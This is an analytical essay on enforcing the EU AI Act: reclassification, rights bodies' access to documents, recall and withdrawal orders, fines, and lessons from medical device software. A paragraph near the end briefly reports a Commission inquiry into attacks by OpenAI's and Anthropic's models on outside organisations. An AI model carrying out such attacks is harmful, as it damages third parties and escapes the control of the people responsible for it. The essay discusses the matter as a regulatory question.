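Under Article 80, an authority with sufficient reason to doubt a provider's classification can examine it against Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. It should compare the provider's written assessment with how employers use the tool. If it concludes that the system is high-risk, it must require the provider to meet all the requirements for such systems. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid those requirements can be fined. Article 80 covers only providers that rely on the Article 6(3) exemption. If a provider claims that its system falls outside Annex III altogether, the authority would have to use its ordinary powers over non-conforming products.

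People are also likely to disagree in good faith about whether a system is high-risk. Some of FRA's interviewees classified the same system differently. FRA also cites a 2023 review of more than 100 business AI systems by the German initiative appliedAI, which classed 18% as high-risk and could not clearly classify 40%. That review predates the exemption, which may have taken some systems out of the high-risk class but added four conditions that providers and authorities can dispute.

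The Commission proposed abolishing the register of exempted systems, but the proposal failed. The EU's data protection bodies opposed it, warning that providers would claim the exemption without critical analysis, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. If authorities overturn many of the registered exemptions, the Commission could use those cases as evidence for deleting one of the four conditions for exemption. Article 6(7) allows it to delete a condition when necessary to maintain protection.

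### Working with the bodies that protect rights

A product inspector may be able to measure a gap between a system's results for men and women without knowing whether equality law permits it. Article 79 therefore requires the authority to inform and cooperate with the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, data protection authorities and ombudsmen. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights organisation, reports that 25 member states had named 210 of these bodies by May 2025.

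The 2026 amendment changed how these bodies obtain documents under Article 77. The original article did not specify whom they had to ask, so they could approach a provider or deployer directly. Now they send the request to the market surveillance authority, which must grant access without undue delay and, where necessary, get the documents from the company. If Anna complains to an equality body, that body can ask the authority for the screener's bias tests.

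Rights bodies may still request information directly from companies where other EU or national law allows it, as recital 36 of the amendment confirms. The equality body could therefore ask Anna's employer for its recruitment records while the authority obtains the technical documentation.

Supporters of the change expect it to save work because a provider no longer has to answer the same question from several bodies. The authority also learns early if one of those bodies suspects discrimination. The EDPB, which represents the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises the EU institutions, supported a central point of contact (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*, they also wanted legislators to clarify that the authority's role was administrative and to leave data protection authorities'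 independence and powers intact.

Rights bodies objected to the proposal. *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter from the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), warned that market surveillance authorities would become gatekeepers who could delay or filter information. But IHREC welcomed the wider scope, because Article 77 would no longer be limited to documents on Annex III systems.

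Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, argued that the change could also conflict with Directive 2024/1499, which gives equality bodies effective access to the information they need to establish discrimination. Their statement was sent to the Dutch Senate with College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). In it, they also asked legislators to move the duty of mutual assistance into a recital so that it would not burden independent bodies, but legislators left it in the article.

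How much the change matters will depend on national law. An equality body that can already compel a software company to hand over documents loses little, but one without that power has to rely on the market surveillance authority, which may be short of staff and has no fixed deadline. The AI Office, by comparison, has 30 days to pass on information about a general-purpose model. A similar deadline in Article 77 would have answered much of the objection about delay.

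IHREC also asked authorities to refer possible rights problems before they open a formal evaluation, so that rights experts can contribute from the start. The Irish commission argues that documents too technical for a rights body's lawyers to use should count as insufficient, which would entitle the body to request a technical test.

### Whether product law suits fundamental rights

Some scholars doubt that a law designed for unsafe products can protect rights at all. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that product safety standards focus on technical measures, while many harms arise from how people and organisations use a system. For example, a recruitment screening tool that passes its test can still harm women if an employer sets it to penalise career breaks.

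There is also no established way to assess rights as risks. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) calls applying rights directly "a formidable challenge" and finds that the concept of legal risk still lacks foundations. According to the *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), existing impact assessments cover one right or a group of related rights, but the AI Act seems to require a review of all rights. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) asks whether all Charter rights will be protected equally and what role market surveillance authorities will have in identifying breaches.

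Legislators translated rights into requirements that an inspector can check. For example, the provider of a CV screener must examine its training data for bias to prevent discrimination, and must let recruiters override the ranking so that they can correct automated mistakes. Specialist bodies can contribute where these requirements are not enough, and equality and data protection law still apply.

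FRA's interviews suggest that providers are not ready for this. None of the providers and deployers interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly considered data protection, technical problems and business risks, and some tested for bias. No interviewee in the employment sector mentioned the right to engage in work, and none in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Providers are unlikely to include a right in their risk management files if they have never considered it.

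FRA conducted the interviews between summer 2024 and early 2025, long before the requirements applied, and 38 people are too few to represent the whole market. Awareness of discrimination had also improved since FRA's 2020 study. The interviews show how much providers have to learn, but not whether they will learn it through enforcement.

The objection is weaker for discrimination than for due process. A paired test can show whether a first name changes the result, and equality law provides a rule for judging any difference. Whether Anna receives a useful explanation and a genuine second look depends on her employer. An inspector can confirm that the screener has an override button, but must investigate the employer to find out whether anyone uses it.

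The Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which some deployers must carry out before using a high-risk system, could reveal such problems. But Article 27 requires this assessment mainly from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems, so an ordinary private employer can use the CV screener without one.

FRA considers self-assessment effective only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough resources and expertise in fundamental rights. Its earlier research found that some data protection authorities lacked the resources for their existing duties. A government can also add an equality body to the Article 77 list without giving it staff who can interpret the results of a bias test.

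## Ordering correction, withdrawal or recall

Suppose that in 2028, when the high-risk requirements apply to the CV screener, an authority finds that its provider never examined the training data for bias and that the system ranks women lower as a result. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, the authority first orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the provider refuses, the process can end in a ban across the EU.

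### From the finding to the order

Before it orders anything, the authority must tell the provider what it plans to do and listen to the reply. Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation gives the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the order. The order must state its exact grounds and explain how the provider can challenge it.

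The hearing can change the outcome, for instance if the provider shows that recruiters mislabelled the test CVs or that it has since replaced the faulty version.

If the finding stands, the authority must require the provider to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu can be at most 15 working days, or less if a product law that covers the system has a shorter limit. It can address the order to any "operator", which includes importers, distributors and deployers. If an employer's own settings caused the harm, the authority could order that employer to change them or stop using the screener.

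A provider can switch off a feature within fifteen working days but cannot always repair a model in that time. To detect a gap between acceptance rates of 95% for qualified men and 90% for qualified women, the provider would need to test a retrained screener on about 870 qualified applicants. If two recruiters each spend ten minutes on every CV, labelling alone takes 18 working days. A paired test with changed names needs no labels and could run in a day, but it would miss a bias against career breaks. Providers will therefore often have to suspend the screener, or the part that causes the harm, until the repair is ready.

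The provider must correct every affected system it has supplied anywhere in the EU. If the authority thinks the breach extends beyond its own country, as it usually will for a web service, it informs the Commission and the other member states of its findings and order. They can formally object only if the authority goes on to restrict the screener.

### If the provider refuses

If the deadline passes without adequate action, the authority must take provisional measures to ban or restrict the screener on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, identifying the system and its supply chain, describing the alleged breach and the risk, and reporting the provider's arguments.

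| Step | Usual deadline | For prohibited practices |
|---|---|---|
| Provider responds to the planned order | At least 10 working days | The same |
| Provider complies with the order | At most 15 working days | The same |
| Other authorities or the Commission object | 3 months after the notice | 30 days after the notice |
| Commission decides a disputed case | 6 months after the notice | 60 days after the notice |

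If nobody objects in time, the measure counts as justified, and authorities across the EU must restrict the screener on their own markets without undue delay. One authority can therefore obtain an EU-wide ban if the other 26 stay silent, whether because they agree or because they had no staff available to read the file.

The Union safeguard procedure starts if another authority objects or the Commission considers that the measure breaks EU law. According to *Article 81*, a European Commission page with the legal text, the Commission consults the authority and the provider, evaluates the measure and decides whether it was justified. If it was, every member state must take appropriate measures against the screener, and if not, the authority must lift its ban. If a flaw in a harmonised standard caused the breach, the Commission also starts the procedure for challenging that standard, which can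 end the presumption of conformity for everyone who follows it.

The Commission's six months run from the authority's notice, so if an objection arrives on the last permitted day, the Commission has only three months left to decide. Article 81 has no rule for a missed deadline, so the ban would presumably stay in force in one country while the screener stayed on sale in the others.

Even if every deadline is met, a disputed case takes about seven months from the hearing to the Commission's decision, not counting the investigation. During the last six months, the provider can keep selling in the other 26 countries unless their authorities act on their own. If 10,000 women a year apply through the screener in those countries, about 300 of them would miss out on a shortlist place during those six months that a man with the same CV would have got.

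The shorter deadlines cover, among other things, "nudification" apps, which digitally undress people in photographs. The ban on them took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). If an authority notified a measure against such an app on 14 December, others could object until 13 January, and the Commission would have to settle any dispute by 12 February.

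Under Article 74(4), authorities follow product law instead of these steps for AI in Section A products, such as toys and medical devices, if product law already has a procedure with the same aim and an equivalent level of protection. The deadlines can then differ. The exception does not cover other Annex III systems, so a financial supervisor that finds a fault in a bank's credit-scoring system follows Article 79.

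### What an order means for software

Under the AI Act, disabling a system or taking it out of service also counts as a recall. For the CV screener, withdrawal means accepting no new customers, and recall means cutting off existing ones. Unlike a kettle manufacturer, the provider can do both from its own servers within minutes and reach every customer. But a sudden shutdown would disrupt employers in the middle of hiring, so the authority may prefer a milder measure that removes the harm.

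A national ban requires the provider to block customers in one country. If the provider blocks by billing address, an employer based in Vienna might keep using a hiring screener banned in Germany to fill jobs in Munich, and it is unclear whether the German ban would cover that. Blocking by internet address catches more users, but they can get round it with a virtual private network. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the Italian data protection authority, and restored it after adding an age check and more information about its use of data. That order predated the AI Act and concerned data protection, but the technical step would be the same.

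**Disabling a function.** If the gap between men and women comes from the score for career continuity, the provider can give that score no weight and leave the rest of the system running. The authority should then repeat its tests, because another feature, such as total years of experience, may carry much the same information.

Reverting to an older version works if an update introduced the fault and the provider has kept the earlier model. That version may lack recent security fixes, and the authority needs evidence that the older version treated women better than the current one.

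Correcting a bias that the model has had from the start may require retraining it with new data or a new training goal. The effects of retraining are hard to predict. A model retrained to treat men and women alike could become less accurate for older applicants, so the authority should ask for test results for each group before it closes the case.

**Removing the model from products.** A talking toy that runs its model locally can receive a replacement only when it connects to the internet, so a toy that stays offline keeps the old version. The authority also has to find companies that have built the model into their own products. A vendor that sells the CV screener under its own brand is itself a provider, so the authority may need to issue it a separate order.

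The vendor could argue that its version is a different system, so the finding does not apply to it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) finds that the AI Act has no test for whether two stand-alone high-risk systems are the same. It proposes treating them as identical if they perform the same function, must meet the same requirements and meet them to the same degree. Two brands with different interfaces could pass this test. An authority can also reduce the problem by identifying the model in its orders, for example by its hash, so that a new brand name makes no difference.

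None of these measures helps the women the screener has already rejected, because Article 79 does not require employers to reopen old decisions. However, a provider that corrects a non-compliant system must inform its deployers, which gives employers a reason to review earlier rankings.

Such orders also assume that a system has clear limits. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act tacitly treats AI systems as bounded at deployment and fairly stable in their risks. They think this fits poorly with AI agents, which plan and act over long periods using outside tools. Switching off a recruitment agent, for example, would not undo the messages it had sent to candidates, and the assessments it had saved in an employer's files would stay in use. Gardhouse et al. also warn that dividing enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay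 intervention.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A provider can disable the CV screener only while it controls the servers the screener runs on. If it has published the model's weights (its parameters), anyone may have downloaded them and be running the screener on their own computer. The provider can delete its own copy and ask platforms such as Hugging Face to remove theirs, but it cannot switch off the other copies and may not know who has them. Searching for copies by file hash will miss any that users have altered.

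The European Parliament and Council took account of this in the rules on nudification. Recital 12 of the 2026 amendment says that providers should respond when people circumvent their safeguards, but only with measures that are reasonable for the system and its "release and distribution strategy", and gives open-source releases as an example. A provider that has published a model's weights might release a safer version and warn against using the old one, but people who want to misuse the old version will ignore the warning.

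An order can still stop much of the commercial use. A vendor that sells a product built on the published model can be identified, and an employer that runs its own copy is a deployer, so the authority can send orders to both. Private users and anonymous services will be much harder to reach.

If a website offers a dangerous system and nothing else would eliminate a serious risk, the Market Surveillance Regulation lets authorities demand the removal of content that refers to the system. If the website does not comply, they can have internet companies restrict access to the site. Authorities have no agreed scale for deciding when a risk to fundamental rights is serious. This should be less of an obstacle for nudification, since the recitals of the amendment already describe the risk as severe.

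On 3 December 2026, a day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement. A general image generator can comply by adding filters, but a site whose only function is nudification cannot be corrected, so authorities will have to get it closed or blocked.

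### When a repaired system becomes a new one

A provider that retrains its model to comply with an order may have to assess the system again. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which under Article 3(23) is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining to remove an unexpected bias is usually unplanned and is meant to affect compliance.

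As worded, the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification covers improvements too. It requires only that compliance "is affected", and recital 128 extends the idea to changes that "may affect" it. Ferrario compares this with the Machinery Regulation, under which an unplanned change is substantial only if it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. The comparison weakens the argument a provider could make that the AI Act's rule is meant for changes that make a system worse.

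The burden is modest for the CV screener because its provider carries out the assessment itself, but a biometric system that needs a notified body could be off the market for months. The second assessment has some value in both cases, since a repair made under a three-week deadline may well introduce a new fault.

Changes planned in advance are exempt. Under Article 43(4), this includes changes to systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider set out the changes in the technical documentation at the first assessment. US regulators accept similar change plans for medical AI.

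The screener's provider could write in its plan, for instance, that it retrains the model every month on the same kinds of data. It would release a new version only if the version found at least 95% of qualified applicants and changing the first name altered the result in no more than 1% of pairs. The plan could also state how the provider would rebalance the training data if a monthly test failed, and the ordered repair might then count as planned. A plan that allowed any improvement the provider chose would make the first assessment meaningless, so authorities should check that the limits are specific enough for a new version to fail them.

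Ferrario also proposes a test for whether a changed system is still the same one. The system must keep the same function and meet the same requirements to the same degree. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital uses a system to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the system in a series of overnight updates, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its results. The hospital's engineers also make their own changes. Under Ferrario's test, the result is a new system unless the original documentation allowed for the changes, even though the provider insists it is the same one.

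The test would help inspectors by making providers state in advance what has to stay constant. But applied strictly, it would count every successfully repaired system as a new one, because the repaired screener treats women better than before. It also combines accuracy, fairness and other requirements into a single level, and nobody has agreed how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Ferrario presents the test as a conceptual tool rather than a validated procedure. An authority could still use the idea by comparing each measure in the technical documentation separately, before and after the change.

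Providers of screeners sold before December 2027 have another reason not to fix them, because redesigning a screener to remove a bias could end its exemption from the high-risk requirements.

### Fines

An authority can fine a provider as well as ordering a correction. Member states write the detailed rules, within ceilings set by Article 99. The top one, for prohibited practices, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*, which stresses that actual fines depend on each case. The table applies the ceilings to three invented companies, a start-up, a small mid-cap and a large developer:

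| Breach | Ceiling | Turnover €5 million | Turnover €100 million | Turnover €20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €350,000 | €35 million | €1.4 billion |
| Most other duties | €15 million or 3% | €150,000 | €3 million | €600 million |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €50,000 | €1 million | €200 million |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. Except for prohibited practices, the 2026 amendment extended the lower ceiling to small mid-caps, which are slightly too big to count as medium-sized. The company with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 35% of a year's turnover for a prohibited practice, while the largest developer could be fined at most 7%.

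### How the AI Office decides a case

If the CV screener's provider also built the general-purpose model inside it, the AI Office handles the case. In Articles 75a to 75d, the European Parliament and Council gave the Office its own procedure, which resembles the Commission's procedure for competition cases.

The AI Office can open an investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and must notify the company if it opens one. Before deciding that the company broke the rules, it must send the company preliminary findings that explain the measures it is considering. The company can respond and has a right of access to the file. If the AI Office then confirms the breach, it orders the necessary measures within a "reasonable period", which is not capped at 15 working days, and can add a fine. It must publish the decision and name the company.

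The company can avoid this outcome by offering commitments, such as retraining the screener and letting an outside auditor test it every three months. If the AI Office accepts the commitments, it makes them binding and closes the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision relied on incomplete or misleading information from the company. Commitments can get the screener fixed sooner than a contested decision would, but an applicant who wants compensation may then have no official finding of a breach to rely on in court.

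The AI Office can impose periodic penalty payments to force a company to cooperate or comply, of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about €55 million a day, so it could owe up to €2.7 million daily. A year of payments at the maximum rate would total 5% of its annual turnover, more than the 3% ceiling on a fine for most breaches.

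The AI Office can also fine companies under its supervision for breaches not listed in Article 99(4), such as neglecting AI literacy. National authorities can do this only if their country's law provides for it.

Other member states have no formal right to object to the AI Office's decisions, so the Union safeguard procedure does not apply. Articles 75a to 75d contain no separate emergency procedure, but Recital 33 of the amendment leaves the AI Office free to use the general power in Article 16(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation to order corrections, withdrawals and recalls. This would probably be its quickest route.

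Companies can challenge a decision before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine or a periodic penalty. The company has to comply during the case unless the court suspends the decision.

The AI Office has five years to impose a fine and another five to collect it. For a continuing breach, the first period starts on the day the breach ends. Rijo reports that under the draft regulation of October 2026, each of six investigative steps would restart the first period, up to a limit of ten years. The extra time would help in slow cases about how a model was trained, but it would also reduce the pressure on the AI Office to finish them.

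### First measures under the Act

News searches up to early December 2026 found no order to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system under the AI Act, and no fine. An authority may still have persuaded a company to change its system but not announced it.

Spain's AI supervisory agency has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026). But Spain's implementing law was still a draft in June 2026, which might give a company grounds to contest a fine. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government finished its first checks on prohibited practices in September. Member states shared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at a meeting of the AI Board on 18 November, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

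The Commission's most advanced known case concerns general-purpose models rather than AI systems. It is about attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on outside organisations. In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk. The same month, three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market.

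Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in September that in "extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers a recall unlikely but advises developers to build products so that they can switch models easily. US restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed how suddenly a model can become unavailable.

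Recalling the model inside the start-up's CV screener would also stop the screener. The start-up could switch to another company's model, but the rankings would change. Once the high-risk rules apply, the switch would probably count as a substantial modification unless the start-up had planned for it.

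## Earlier cases: medical device software

EU authorities already supervise medical software that ranks people by statistical estimates, such as hospital programs that flag possible strokes on brain scans or warn that a patient is about to deteriorate. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation, has governed the sale of such programs since May 2021, and its deadlines for incident reports are almost the same as the AI Act's. There is more evidence under this regulation than under any other product law about how machine-learning software fails after sale and who notices the failures.

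### When software counts as a medical device

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating a disease. A program that only stores scans or sends them to another hospital does not count. In 2017 the Court of Justice decided in the Snitem case that a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations can be a medical device, even though it does not act on the patient's body.

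Devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the regulation classifies software:

| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| The same, if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery | IIb |
| The same, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III |
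| Monitors bodily processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
| Anything else | I |

A program might flag suspected bleeding on brain scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first. A missed bleed can kill, which suggests that the program belongs in class III. The manufacturer may argue that the program only changes the order of the queue and that radiologists still read every scan.

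Manufacturers of class I software assess it themselves. For class IIa and above, a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management and reviews technical documentation. It audits the manufacturer again at least once a year and must approve changes that could affect safety. A notified body has therefore examined the company behind the brain-scan program before any authority gets involved, but no outsider will have done this for the CV screener.

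### Reports and powers after sale

Under Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, within 10 days if someone died or their health unexpectedly became much worse, and within 2 days if the incident threatens public health. An incident counts as serious if it led to such harm or "might have led" to it, so a manufacturer may have to report a bleed that its program missed even if a radiologist caught it. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, by contrast, covers only harm that has happened.

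Article 88 also requires manufacturers to report a significant rise in minor incidents or expected side effects if it could make the device's risks unacceptable compared with its benefits. This duty suits statistical software. Suppose the brain-scan program normally raises a false alarm on 50 of every 1,000 healthy scans, and this rises to 80. No single false alarm would justify a report, but a rise this large would happen by chance far less than once in a thousand times. The AI Act requires providers to monitor performance but has no equivalent duty to report trends.

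A manufacturer that corrects or recalls a device for safety reasons must also send its users a field safety notice, which explains the fault and what to do about it. The authority can comment on the draft unless the matter is urgent. Under Article 89, the authority evaluates the manufacturer's investigation. If the same problem affects several countries, their authorities choose one of them to coordinate.

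Articles 93 to 100 of the Medical Device Regulation give authorities much the same powers as they have over other products, from unannounced inspections to recalls. They can also demand free samples and, where necessary, inspect hospitals. Other member states have two months to object to a national measure. If the Commission has not settled the dispute within eight months of the notification, the measure counts as justified, a rule the AI Act does not have.

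### How the AI Act joins device law

The AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national device authorities meet, published joint guidance in June 2025. That guidance, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), states that device law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, so the AI Act applies alongside it. In practice, the Act's high-risk class covers device software from class IIa upwards, but not most class I software or systems that a hospital builds for its own use.

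The manufacturer can use one quality management system and must draw up a single technical file for both device law and the AI Act. The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of its device assessment. But for classes IIa and IIb, it reads the files of only a sample of similar devices, and the Medical Device Coordination Group confirms that sampling also applies to AI. A notified body could therefore certify a manufacturer's whole range without reading the file of the brain-scan program. Manufacturers will report injuries under device law and only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations under the AI Act.

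The AI Act's high-risk requirements are due to apply to most AI-enabled medical devices in August 2028, but they may never do so in their current form. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law to reduce the burden on manufacturers. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites delays in patients' access to devices as one reason for the reform. The proposal would also move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, which now includes machinery. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, AI devices would then formally remain within the Act but would not have to meet its high-risk requirements. The Commission could later add AI rules to device law, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that it would have to take the Act's requirements into account.

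The same question came up in the negotiations on the 2026 amendment. Parliament voted on 26 March to move devices to Section B, according to Medical Device Network, a trade publication. The Council disagreed, and its position prevailed in the agreement of 7 May, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. Devices stayed in Section A, but the separate reform of device law continued. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected that reform to become the main forum for the dispute.

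Parliament's health committee has since approved its version of the reform, which largely keeps the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026) and must still agree a final text with the Council.

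In September, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned against taking medical devices out of the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026). The manufacturers' and testing companies' lobbies both have money at stake, since manufacturers pay for assessments and some testing companies are notified bodies that sell them. If devices were taken out, inspectors would lose the AI Act's explicit right of access to training data.

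The Commission has also proposed relaxing Rule 11 so that some software falls into a lower class and no longer needs a notified body, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). The AI Act classifies a device as high-risk only if it needs an outside assessment, so software that dropped to class I would lose its high-risk status even if devices stayed in Section A.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The best evidence on what happens after sale comes from the US, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, and researchers can match that list with the agency's recall database. US recalls include corrections such as software updates, so a recalled device often stays in use.

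*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices with recalls recorded up to November 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and added incident reports and European safety notices.

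| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices recalled | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 43 of 903 (4.8%) |
| Time to recall | 43% of recalls within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days |
| Most common problem | Diagnostic or measurement errors, 109 of 182 recalls | Usage problems, 12 of the 43 recalled devices |
| Devices without reported clinical evidence | 2.8 times the odds of a recall | 7.8% recalled, against 2.6% with a clinical study |

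The 182 recalls in the first study involved fewer than 182 separate faults, because Lee and colleagues counted a recall once for every device it affected. Even so, the share that came within a year was about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, known as 510(k). This route lets a manufacturer gain clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a new trial on patients. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still open, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

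In both studies, devices without published clinical evidence were recalled more often, but the strength of the link is uncertain. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics, devices with missing information on clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of other devices, with a plausible range from 0.84 to 3.52. The range includes 1, so the data do not rule out there being no effect. Companies that run trials might also be more careful and design better products, in which case requiring trials of everyone would help less than the raw figures suggest.

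Many of these recalls may have had little to do with the AI, since a scanner can be recalled for a hardware fault such as a bad cable. Ren and colleagues found that 12.1% of devices combining software with hardware were recalled, compared with only 2.1% of software sold on its own. The lower figure is the better comparison for a product such as the CV screener, though it could also be low because faults in pure software are harder to see.

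A device is recalled only if it has a fault and somebody finds it. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The study suggests that investors may push these companies to launch devices too early. These companies may also sell more units, which gives more doctors the chance to notice a fault, or have larger complaints departments. An authority that held a high number of recalls against a company would discourage companies from looking for faults.

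The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the 2025 study's figures, but the study used public FDA data, so other researchers can repeat the match. The study left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, which is probably a larger gap than the lack of confirmation.

Clinical studies do not always show how a device works for different groups. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found published clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices. Only one of the 13 gave results by sex, and two gave them by age.

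### What incident reports miss

Incident reports should precede a recall, and the FDA collects them in a public database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 linked to 823 AI-enabled devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter with an app, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their manufacturers may report more diligently, and incident rates can't be calculated because nobody knows how often people used each device. The counts therefore don't show that these two products are the worst.

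None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether a health professional had reported it, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Location matters more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model trained on one hospital's patients may do worse on another's.

Other reports described the event wrongly. Both deaths in the data involved users of the glucose meter, and neither report indicated that the device was to blame. In January 2019 a patient received a negative result from HeartFlow, a service that uses scans to assess blood flow to the heart. The patient later developed severe chest pain, and a new scan led to urgent treatment. The company reported an injury but then traced the false result to a mistake by one of its analysts, so someone who counted only the database's categories would have wrongly blamed the software.

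The opposite mistake is probably more common, but the software's part in it goes unrecorded. Suppose the brain-scan program fails to flag a small bleed, and the tired radiologist who reads the scan hours later misses it too. The hospital records a missed diagnosis, but nobody reports the software because nobody asks whether the radiologist would have looked harder if the program had not put the scan at the bottom of the queue.

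*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI in healthcare, describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the image had led to the advice did not significantly reduce this effect. An incident that a hospital records as "user error" can therefore start with the software.

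Some faults cannot appear in any single report. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease. The estimate could still be right for any one healthy patient, since it leaves a 20% chance of being healthy. The program is clearly badly wrong only when someone finds that just 30 of the 100 have the disease. Similarly, no single application would show that a CV screener ranks women slightly lower. A doctor who finds a program useless may also ignore it without reporting it, which helps the patient but leaves the regulator unaware of the problem.

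Even recalled devices often have no report on record. Ren and colleagues studied 43 recalls and, for the devices in 22 of them, found neither a US incident report nor a European safety notice.

### How far European data exist

The EU has no official list of AI-enabled devices, so nobody can calculate what share of those on the European market have been recalled. Eudamed, the EU's database for medical devices, should eventually make incident data easier to compare. The Commission required companies to use the database's first four modules from May 2026, but these did not include the module for incident reports.

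Field safety notices are the best substitute, because national authorities publish them. Ren and colleagues collected notices from the websites of 18 regulators, 16 of them in EU countries, and found 179 separate notices about 39 AI-enabled devices. They searched only for devices on the US list, so the count excludes products sold only in Europe.

The notices still seem useful as a signal. Of the 25 devices with a European notice but no matching US incident report, seven (28%) had a US recall, compared with 2.7% of devices with neither a notice nor a report. The link is partly circular, because a manufacturer that corrects a product worldwide will produce both a notice and a recall. But if providers of AI systems had to publish similar notices, an authority could collect them at little cost.

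### Two cases

**A contraceptive app in Sweden.** Natural Cycles is an app that uses a woman's daily temperature to estimate which days she is fertile. In 2017 a notified body certified it as a contraceptive. From September to December that year, staff at Södersjukhuset, a hospital in Stockholm, counted 37 users of the app among 668 women seeking abortions. They reported the app to the Swedish Medical Products Agency in January 2018.

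The agency could not tell from the number alone whether the app was faulty. According to the manufacturer's own figures, about 7% of women who use the app in a typical way become pregnant within a year, so 10,000 users would have about 700 pregnancies a year. The agency therefore had to obtain data on unintended pregnancies among all Swedish users and compare the rate with the one in the app's certification file.

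The agency closed the case in September 2018, after eight months. The pregnancy rate matched the one in the company's file, so the agency left the app on the market but had the company explain the risk of pregnancy more clearly in the app and its instructions. The case came under the older device directives, but an authority could handle the CV screener in the same way. It could start from a cluster of cases that someone outside the company has noticed and compare it with the performance the provider declared.

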